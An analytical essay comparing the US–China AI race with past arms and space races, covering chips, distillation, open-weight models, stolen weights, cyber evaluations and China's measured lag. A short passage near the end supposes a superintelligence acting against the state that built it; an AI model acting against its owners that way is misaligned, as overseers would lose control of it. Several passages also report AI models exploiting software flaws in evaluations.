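This reasoning could be circular if we judge second place worthless only because a state gave up. For the Moon race, Kennedy's memo and the unused Zond spacecraft are independent evidence that first place mattered most. Prestige can also give a state reason to continue. Britain and France wanted the bomb partly for status, and being third or fourth to get it was good enough.

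The Soviet Union could do without Skif, its own space laser weapon, because decoys and better missiles promised to preserve its ability to retaliate. In 1945 it had no comparably cheap way to counter the atomic bomb. So a rival may stop copying a military technology if it can protect itself in some other way, although it will then put its effort into that instead.

Germany's 1942 decision fits neither pattern. Its leaders thought the bomb would arrive too late to be useful, whoever built it first. These cases mostly involve the same two countries, so they can't show how often a lead discourages a rival. But no state in them stopped seeking security because its rival was too far ahead.

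| Race | Who was ahead | Whom the other side believed ahead | What the other side did | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | The United States, from about 1942 | Americans feared Germany was | The United States launched a crash programme; Germany declined to | Fear of a German monopoly; German doubts about time and resources |
| ICBMs, 1957–61 | The United States, probably from 1959 | Americans thought the Soviet Union was | The United States sped up | Sputnik, Soviet bluffing and poor intelligence |
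| ICBMs, 1961–70 | The United States | Soviet leaders knew the United States was | The Soviet Union waited for a better missile, then caught up | A second force could still retaliate |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1946–55 | The United States, by less than Moscow thought | Soviet leaders thought the United States was | The Soviet Union began early and sped up in 1950 | Fuchs's documents, Truman's decision and distrust |
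| Moon landing, 1961–76 | The United States, from the mid-1960s | Both sides increasingly thought the United States was | The Soviet Union abandoned its programme | A failed rocket and little value in coming second |
| SDI, 1983–91 | The United States in research, though nobody had a working shield | Soviet leaders took the American effort seriously | The Soviet Union dropped its space laser and planned countermeasures | Cheaper ways to keep its missiles effective; arms control |
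| Conventional and nuclear forces since 2002 | The United States, by a shrinking margin | China knew the United States was | China built up its forces | Economic growth and fear of American power |

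## In what ways is AI unlike the bomb?

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb because being the second country to have one was worth a great deal, but it gave up on sending people to the Moon partly because a second landing was worth little. To predict whether a rival would give up on AI, we need to know what coming second would be worth and how hard it would be to keep up. Most differences between AI and the bomb make a rival less likely to give up on AI than Stalin was to give up on the bomb. The main exceptions are the shortage of advanced chips and the possibility that AI will speed up AI research.

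In the works that Hatz reviewed, critics of the comparison often point out that AI is software, that private companies build it, that it changes quickly, and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. These critics were mostly asking whether nuclear treaties and inspections would work for AI, but the differences also affect a rival's decision about whether to continue its own programme.

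### Improvement by degrees

If Stalin had closed the Soviet bomb programme in 1948, a year before its first test, he would have had some reactors and no bomb. AI improves by degrees, and even a mediocre model can translate documents or write simple software. A state that is behind therefore benefits from each year's work and has less reason to close its programme. It can also scale back its aims more easily, by giving up on matching the best models while it keeps improving its own.

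A rival may also never learn that it has lost. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman recalls that the United States detected the first Soviet test from radioactive dust that American and British weather aircraft had collected on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington needed more evidence before they believed it. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. He thinks people may accept only gradually that it has arrived, and that neither side's intelligence services will be able to tell exactly when. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's prediction that rivals will concede once they know they won't win, because there may be no moment when they know it.

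### Public releases and hidden models

Every government learned of Hiroshima within a day or so, but no foreign physicist got an American bomb to examine. AI companies demonstrate their lead several times a year by selling access to new models. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that the companies' business depends on spreading the product quickly and widely, while governments work hard to keep control of their nuclear weapons. Rivals can see from each release what is possible and test their own models against it.

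Companies also hold some models back. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access but did not release the model to the public. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares this situation to the years from 1945 to 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He writes that for at least six months the United States would have a model of this kind and China would not.

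The comparison partly fits, since China's leaders could read about Mythos but couldn't use it. But six months is an eighth of the time the atomic monopoly lasted. China also had capable models of its own when Mythos appeared, whereas the Soviet Union didn't have a working reactor in 1945.

A hidden model could discourage a rival that believed the company's claims about it. But the rival might dismiss the claims as advertising, or assume the model was even more capable than claimed. When Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, the Americans believed him and built more missiles.

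### Uses besides war

In 1945 an atomic bomb was useful only as a weapon. AI is a general-purpose technology, and Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that, for this reason, competition in AI as a whole isn't an arms race, although there may be one in its military uses. A government that lost hope of matching American military AI would still want AI for its factories, hospitals and software companies. Many of the same chips, engineers and models would serve both military and civilian purposes.

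A civilian programme can keep a military option open, as it did in France, where Gaillard's plan for nuclear power supplied plutonium before any government had decided to build a bomb. Civilian and military uses overlap more in AI, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in an enemy's. Even if a government sincerely gave up military AI, its companies would keep producing much of what it needed to start again.

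AI's military uses are also visible enough to worry rivals. Ferguson cites press reports that the Pentagon used AI to help select targets in its 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. He thinks the reports almost certainly exaggerate how much AI mattered, but expects them to frighten America's adversaries anyway. So a rival has both commercial and military reasons to continue its AI programme.

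### Companies instead of a state project

In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), a column of October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze argues that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project makes the present look more reassuring than it is. He describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy, whereas the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, who paid for it first from technology companies' cash reserves and increasingly through Wall Street. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two "polar opposites", because the American government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. A commentary in the South China Morning Post says the Genesis Mission turns the American state from a "sovereign owner" into a "mere tenant" of private companies.

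Stalin could have ended the Soviet bomb programme with one decree. China's government could also order its AI companies to stop, but it would have to shut down several businesses that have customers and investors and that it did not need to create. If only one company gave up, its staff and customers could move to another. This makes a country less likely to abandon AI, even if individual companies often do.

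Private ownership also makes it harder for the leader to promise restraint. A rival would be more willing to stop if it trusted the United States not to exploit its weakness, but companies that profit from the race have a reason to oppose such a promise. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used the threat of China to seek government contracts and lighter regulation, though some of their executives no doubt believe the threat is real. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war".

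On the other hand, AI investors can lose patience in a way that Stalin's planners couldn't. Ferguson cites an estimate that investing $9 trillion in AI over five years would require about $900 billion in annual profit, which implies about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue. If the money ran out, companies on either side might cancel their largest projects, regardless of who was ahead.

### How AI capability spreads

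AI capability can spread in more ways than knowledge of the bomb could, and most of them don't require spies. Ord reports one Soviet estimate that spies collected around 10,000 pages on the bomb, and he estimates that Western breakthroughs took roughly two months to two years to reach Moscow.

| Route | What the follower gets | Closest atomic equivalent | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Joliot-Curie's papers; the Smyth Report | Chips, data and skilled staff |
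| Open-weight models | A finished model | None | Chips to run it |
| Distillation | Part of a stronger model's ability | Copying a machine by studying how it behaves | A model of its own and chips to train it |
| Stolen weights | A finished secret model | Stealing a complete bomb | Chips to run it |

Published research spreads methods in AI, as it did in atomic physics before the war. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and anyone could use it. Atomic physicists stopped publishing much sooner, though according to Ord, Soviet physicists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. Publication also helps only those who notice it, and AI researchers follow each other's work far more closely than atomic physicists did. An American paper of 1940 on neptunium,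 the element that decays into plutonium, was no use to the Soviet programme until spies drew attention to plutonium three years later.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Hatz notes that open-weight models have no direct nuclear parallel and may weaken efforts to control AI by controlling chips. A follower can download the finished model, skip most of the expensive training and build on the result, and the developer can't take it back.

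Distillation works even on models whose weights are secret, because the follower needs only the model's answers to train on, though it needs a very large number of them. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company also lobbies for tighter restrictions on China.

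Fuchs had to get a job at Los Alamos, while a rival needs only user accounts to distil a model. But the rival learns less, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it, whereas Fuchs explained how the bomb worked and why. The rival also can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself. Distillation can therefore keep a rival close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake it.

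Stolen weights would help a rival more than anything Fuchs passed on. His drawings reached Moscow in 1945, but Kurchatov still needed four years to obtain the plutonium. A rival that copied the weights of a secret model could use it within days, given enough chips. The Modern War Institute essay points out that American AI companies keep their secrets on corporate networks, outside secure government sites. But the rival's advantage wouldn't last, because without the people and methods that produced the model, it would have to steal the next one as well.

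A follower with all these routes open is unlikely to fall hopelessly behind, so it has less reason to give up its programme. But it also has less reason to pay for original research, since it can wait for the leader to do the expensive part. A state that waits may spend much less than the leader without having given up.

### Chips and uranium

A follower taking any of these routes still needs chips. According to Ferguson, Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that tighter US restrictions could give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That would be roughly 92% of the two countries' combined total, about the same as the Anglo-American share of high-grade uranium ore in 1945. Whether such a share holds a rival back depends on how easily the rival can find a substitute.

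Stalin made up for a shortage of high-grade uranium ore by using forced labour to mine low-grade ore, but a country short of advanced chips can't solve the problem by adding workers. Factories print the finest patterns on these chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. China can't buy these machines, and Ferguson writes that it therefore can't make advanced chips at scale and at a reasonable cost.

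The compute a rival needs to match the leader also keeps rising, because almost every generation of frontier models has needed more than the last. The Soviet copy of the Nagasaki bomb, by contrast, needed about 6 kilograms of plutonium, like the original, even though the Americans had built bigger bombs since. After training a model, a state still needs chips to run it, and it needs more of them as more people use the model.

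But there are ways round a shortage, as there were for uranium. After the war, small Soviet and American teams used mostly existing engineering to build centrifuges that could separate uranium isotopes. Ord estimates that these were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Better algorithms can similarly reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, although the leader can use them too. China can also make more use of weaker chips because it generates plenty of electricity and builds data centres quickly. And chips are harder to track than uranium because, as Hatz notes, they aren't radioactive.

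Nobody can say with confidence how long the bottleneck will last. ASML took about two decades to turn EUV lithography from a research project into a machine for mass production. A follower should need less time, because it knows that the machine works and can hire people who have built or serviced one. It may also find another way to make the chips, just as the Soviet Union used plutonium for its first bomb and so didn't need a gas diffusion plant. Forecasts that assume China must repeat every step ASML took could therefore overestimate how long it will need, as Groves's forecast for the Soviet bomb did.

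The need for chips is the difference that most makes giving up plausible, because a rival short of chips has a lower chance of success and higher costs. But a shortage also gives the rival a reason to take the supply by force. Ferguson worries that China might take control of Taiwan's chip industry, perhaps without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. The Soviet Union had no similar way to take control of the uranium mines in the Belgian Congo.

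### Could a lead in AI grow?

America's atomic lead over the Soviet Union and China shrank. By Ord's dates, the Soviet delay fell from four years for the atomic bomb to one for the ICBM, and China's fell from 19 years for the atomic bomb to 15 for the hydrogen bomb and 12 for the ICBM. France fell further behind over the same series of weapons, but even in that case American bombs did not speed up American research.

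AI may be different from the bomb because it can do some of the work of improving AI. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. If each better model makes research faster, the company that has it will produce the next one sooner.

Whether this feedback can sustain itself depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a new model makes research 30% faster. If the next improvement of the same size takes 50% more work, it will take about 15% longer than the previous one, so the feedback helps but fades, and progress slows down. If it takes only 20% more work, it will take about 8% less time, and progress will keep speeding up without any extra staff or chips as long as that pattern holds.

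A leader in AI can pull further ahead in capability while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a company's models double in capability after 12 months, again after 6 more, then after 3 and then after 1.5. A rival follows the same path a year later. When the rival starts, the leader is twice as capable. Ten and a half months later, the leader has doubled three more times and the rival hasn't finished its first doubling, so the leader is more than eight times as capable. The rival is still only 12 months behind. The lead in time would also grow if the leader had more chips for its models to run experiments on, and it would shrink if the rival could copy the leader's results.

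The forecasts developers published in 2026 don't describe a lead that grows by itself. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others, including foreign programmes and open-source developers, would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. In June he thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have done so. Anthropic wants the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and says this would take stronger export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A company that expected its own research to put it beyond its rivals' reach would have less need for these measures. But Anthropic has an interest in making the lead look fragile. The forecasts also measure the lead only in time, and a lead that stays the same length could still matter more each year.

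A rival that expects such feedback may give up later, if the gap in capability becomes too wide to close. Until then it has a strong reason to hurry, because falling a few months behind could do far more damage than it did to anyone in 1949.

### Is second place in AI worth having?

Coming second in nuclear weapons was valuable because even a few bombs could deter an attack. Coming second in AI has different benefits. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, and that states gained more from using them widely than from inventing them. If AI follows this pattern, a country a year behind could benefit nearly as much as the leader, or more if its industries adopted AI faster. A state with its own models can also look for flaws in its software before an enemy finds them, and it doesn't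 depend on a foreign company that might cut it off, as Congress cut off Britain in 1946. Anthropic already bars customers in some regions from using Claude.

A weaker model may be little protection against a stronger one. Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who points out that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them. If the leader's model finds flaws that the follower's model misses, the follower is exposed, even if its model would have been considered good a year earlier. But the follower also needs only one flaw to attack, and a second-rate model might still find a way into the leader's power grid or banks. That could deter the leader, though less reliably than a bomb, because a flaw is useless once someone repairs it.

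AI also differs from the bomb in what a state has without its own programme. In 1945 such a state had no bombs, but a state without a frontier AI programme can download an open-weight model or buy access to someone else's, so it gains less from building its own. This is a good reason for a country that trusts its supplier not to bother, but a much weaker one for China, because the United States restricts what China can buy.

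The strongest argument that second place is worthless concerns superintelligence. Rehman describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could get past an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. A state that came second in building one might be unable to deter the winner.

The earlier worked example shows how much a rival's decision depends on whether it believes this. Suppose the state in that example cannot come first. Second place is worth 90 to it if the leader doesn't gain a decisive strategic advantage, and nothing if the leader does. Continuing costs 30. If its programme is certain to succeed, the state stops only when it puts the chance of a decisive advantage above two-thirds. If it thinks its programme has a 60% chance of success, that threshold falls to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but a real government would have to make a similar judgement, and nobody has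 seen a superintelligence to base it on.

Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might act against the state that built it, because developers don't yet know how to make sure that it would do what its owner wanted. Building one first may therefore not be worth much. A government that took this danger seriously could decide to stop its programme even if it was ahead. Its reason would have nothing to do with the American lead, and would apply to the United States too.

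## How has China responded to the American lead in AI?

China has responded to the American lead mostly by trying to catch up. By most measures its best models were four to nine months behind the best American ones in 2026, although American developers had far more computing power. American export controls on chips have slowed Chinese developers but have probably helped China's own chip industry. The Chinese government puts a lot of effort into spreading cheap AI through the economy, and some observers conclude from this that China isn't racing to build the most advanced AI.

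### How many months behind?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares open-weight and closed models regardless of country, and in the first months of 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones.

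Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails the best American models range from about two months to about eight, depending on who picks the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, estimated a lag of about two months from the scores DeepSeek published and about eight months from its own tests (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's technical paper gave a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

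CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then finds when the best American model had the same ability as V4 Pro. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

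The extra months come mostly from tests that DeepSeek didn't report, some of which aren't public. On a public set of school maths competition problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers may train on public test questions, deliberately or not, and a test on which every model scores close to 100% can't show which is ahead. CAISI works for the US government, which wants to lead in AI, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

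CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had ranked it between two much newer American models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the lag on cyber tasks alone. Given five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute gives this second result less weight because it has only a few such networks. In 2025 it had measured lags of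 6 to 10 months.

Those comparisons didn't show whether a Chinese developer could repeat the jump Anthropic made with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, did not repeat it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

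| Who measured, and what | Chinese or open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
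| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.3, summer 2026 | 6–7 months |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which can make it look tiny. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. But on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 in late 2026 and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and says that some tests newly added to the index had set Chinese models back slightly. The percentage depends as much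 on how hard the test is as on the models.

A lag in months also depends on whether one looks back or forward. The figures in the table all look back, counting the months since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, explains that one can also look forward and ask how long China will take to reach today's American level. If American developers made their latest gains in six months and Chinese developers will need nine to match them, China is six months behind looking back and nine looking forward.

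Public release dates probably make the American lead look shorter than it is, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for this, based on one analyst's guess, which raises Epoch AI's estimate of the lead from seven months to nine.

### Chips and money

The American lead in computing power is much larger than a few months' lag would suggest. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. About 2.7 million of China's were American chips weakened to comply with export rules, and 1.9 million came from the Chinese company Huawei. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that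 Chinese companies rent abroad. It also counts slow and fast chips equally, which overstates China's relative computing power.

Other measures show a wider gap. ChinaTalk reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. The gap in new production is wider still. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027.

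National totals may matter less than how many chips one developer can gather in one place. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and might keep up with clusters several times larger. It expected that China would no longer be able to keep up by about 2030 if training a single model then takes millions of chips. China has plenty of electricity to run weaker chips, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

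ChinaTalk cites an attempt by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, to explain why the lag is so short. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, the institute estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. It thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead by distilling American models, though this estimate rests on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments with distillation. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers probably gain a little more by following in other ways, such as buying training data that has become cheaper since American companies paid for it.

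Chinese developers also have much less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The largest Chinese technology companies can afford more. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But Chinese companies together spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones did in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

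### From AlphaGo to Mythos

China set out to lead the world in AI before the United States tried to stop it. In July 2017 its government published a national plan to become the world leader by 2030. AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, had beaten a South Korean champion at the board game Go in March 2016, and that match may well have influenced the plan. AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, but that was probably too late to have prompted the plan.

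On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer reports that part of the motive was a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that complied with the rules, but a year later Washington banned those too.

OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the first controls. Some Chinese developers were already building language models, including Z.ai, which had been publishing them since March 2021. Many more started afterwards. The search company Baidu launched a chatbot in March 2023, and Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded that year. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that in Chinese can mean either AGI or merely AI with many uses.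 China's response resembles that of the Soviet Union in 1945, which greatly expanded its existing bomb programme after the United States showed that the weapon worked. But private companies and investors drove most of the Chinese expansion, and they could see a chance to make money as well as a rival to catch.

China responded more quickly to later American demonstrations. Epoch AI compares their effect to that of the first four-minute mile. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, its equivalent, four months later. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors thought R1 meant developers might need fewer chips.

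R1 encouraged the Chinese government as well. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with the country's leading businesspeople. That April Xi told the Politburo that China should be self-reliant in AI and focus on applications. In August the government published its AI Plus plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The targets are for more than 70% of the country to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

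The AI model Mythos Preview caused alarm in China. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The Chinese government pushed domestic companies to match the model, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint (2026). Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had matched it.

Outside tests make Z.ai's claim doubtful. GLM-5.3 was out by late August, so a lag of six to seven months would put it level with American models from early 2026, before Mythos. Z.ai may have meant a model it hasn't published. Defenders still have reason to worry about GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found that it could take security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but users hadn't yet received, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

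### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders say that AI is dangerous and that China must not fall behind in it. At a national AI conference in July 2026, Xi said people should make sure AI is "always under human control". He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a veiled criticism of American chip controls.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States in an article that state media published on 13 September. He also said it threatened Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the armed forces, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for developers to slow down and for the United States to keep its chip controls. On 14 September, a Chinese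 foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Later that month, the two governments nevertheless agreed to talks on AI.

These statements match what the government and companies have done. Being behind even seems to have made some Chinese researchers less inclined to slow down. Mint reports that engineers at top Chinese developers see catastrophe as a distant concern, partly because their models still trail American ones. Qian, who studies Chinese AI, told the newspaper that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things. China also had little reason to trust Amodei's proposal, because it would have slowed American developers while keeping China short of chips.

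### Have export controls slowed China?

Anthropic argues that the controls have been "incredibly successful". Its evidence is that Chinese executives complain of a chip shortage and blame the controls. One, from a large Chinese cloud company, said that American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Liang had also told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip ban, not money. These complaints are fairly good evidence, because the Chinese government would prefer the world to think the controls were useless.

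In Anthropic's view, Chinese developers have kept close to the frontier only by getting round the rules. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, because American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic also blames distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

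Anthropic sees little evidence for some critics' view that the controls will speed up China's chip industry. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan and the national chip investment fund both began years before the controls. Despite enormous spending, China still lacks access to EUV machines and can't make enough of the fast memory that advanced chips need. Anthropic also doesn't expect efficient algorithms to substitute for chips, because finding new algorithms takes many experiments, which also need computing power.

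Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It competes with Chinese developers, whose models are much cheaper, and in September 2026 it was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Its evidence therefore needs checking, but most of its claims about the slowdown hold up. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told Congress in April 2026 that export controls were limiting Chinese developers' access to computing power, though he also cited a shortage of capital.

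It is hard to say how much of the shortage the controls explain. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If those companies spent a quarter as much as American ones, the higher price left them with a little under a sixth as much computing power. Without the controls, the same money would have bought a quarter as much. On these figures, lower spending reduced Chinese companies' computing power more than the controls did. But they might have spent far more if the United States had let them buy the best chips, so the calculation could badly understate the effect of the controls.

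Anthropic is less convincing on whether the controls have sped up Huawei's progress. Its figures show that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but this is compatible with critics' claim that Huawei is further along than it would have been without the controls. Nor does a fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's output show that Huawei's own output fell. If Nvidia's output doubled over the same year, Huawei's would have stayed the same, and if Nvidia's tripled, Huawei's would have grown by half.

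China's chip funds fit both sides of the argument over whether the American export controls of October 2022 made it invest more. The first fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and the second about 204 billion in 2019. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. Anthropic is right that the policy is older than the controls, and the funds were already growing before them. The increase was steeper after the controls, but one fund is too little to establish a trend. The United States had also begun restricting Huawei by the time of the second fund, so the period before October 2022 doesn't clearly show what China would have done without American restrictions.

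The behaviour of Chinese chipmakers' customers is better evidence that the controls helped the industry. In July 2025 Epoch AI found that Chinese chips were catching up with Western ones in specifications, but that their software was unstable and poorly documented. It expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them. Huawei's natural customers therefore didn't want its chips, but the controls took away much of the alternative. DeepSeek has since been adapting its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. This work uncovers faults for Huawei to fix and makes it easier for the next developer to switch.

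The Chinese government wanted companies to switch to Chinese chips even when they could buy American ones. In July 2025 the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, one of its weakened chips, in China. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. So even without the American controls, the government would probably have favoured Chinese chips, but companies would have had less reason to cooperate.

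The controls have therefore probably had both effects, but so far the slowdown has been much larger. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, should perform 2 quadrillion of the simplest operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. This could change if China learns to make advanced chips on its own. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype machine for printing them and hoped for mass production by 2027, but companies often miss such dates.

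The most direct test of the controls so far came in late 2026, when the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and data centres elsewhere in Asia were left with spare capacity. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed new models because it had lost access to chips, and says that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. But American developers were making distillation harder at the same time. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

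### Is China running a different race?

Several analysts think that China is less interested in building the most capable model than in getting AI used. Chan told Congress that both the 2017 plan and AI Plus aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Transformer argues that the American view of AI as a race may rest on a misreading of China's priorities. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security warns that the United States might keep the best technology but lose influence over much of the world as poorer countries come to depend on Chinese models. He is quoted in *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026) ("China is overtaking the US in the AI race thanks to cheap models, Bloomberg writes"), ПРАЙМ's summary of a Bloomberg article.

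Chinese models evidently have commercial value even though they trail American ones, and price is a large part of their appeal. On cyber tasks that both models could solve every time, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST (2025), the American standards agency that includes CAISI. At first, many people tried the models but did little with them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

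The emphasis on adoption could mean that China has partly conceded the frontier, that it is coping with scarce chips, or that its government wanted widespread adoption all along. The timing best supports the last explanation for the government, which was already planning to spread AI through the economy in 2017, five years before the chip controls and before anyone could have known that China would end up seven months behind. But the same plan included the goal of leading the world by 2030, so the government never treated adoption as a substitute for leadership.

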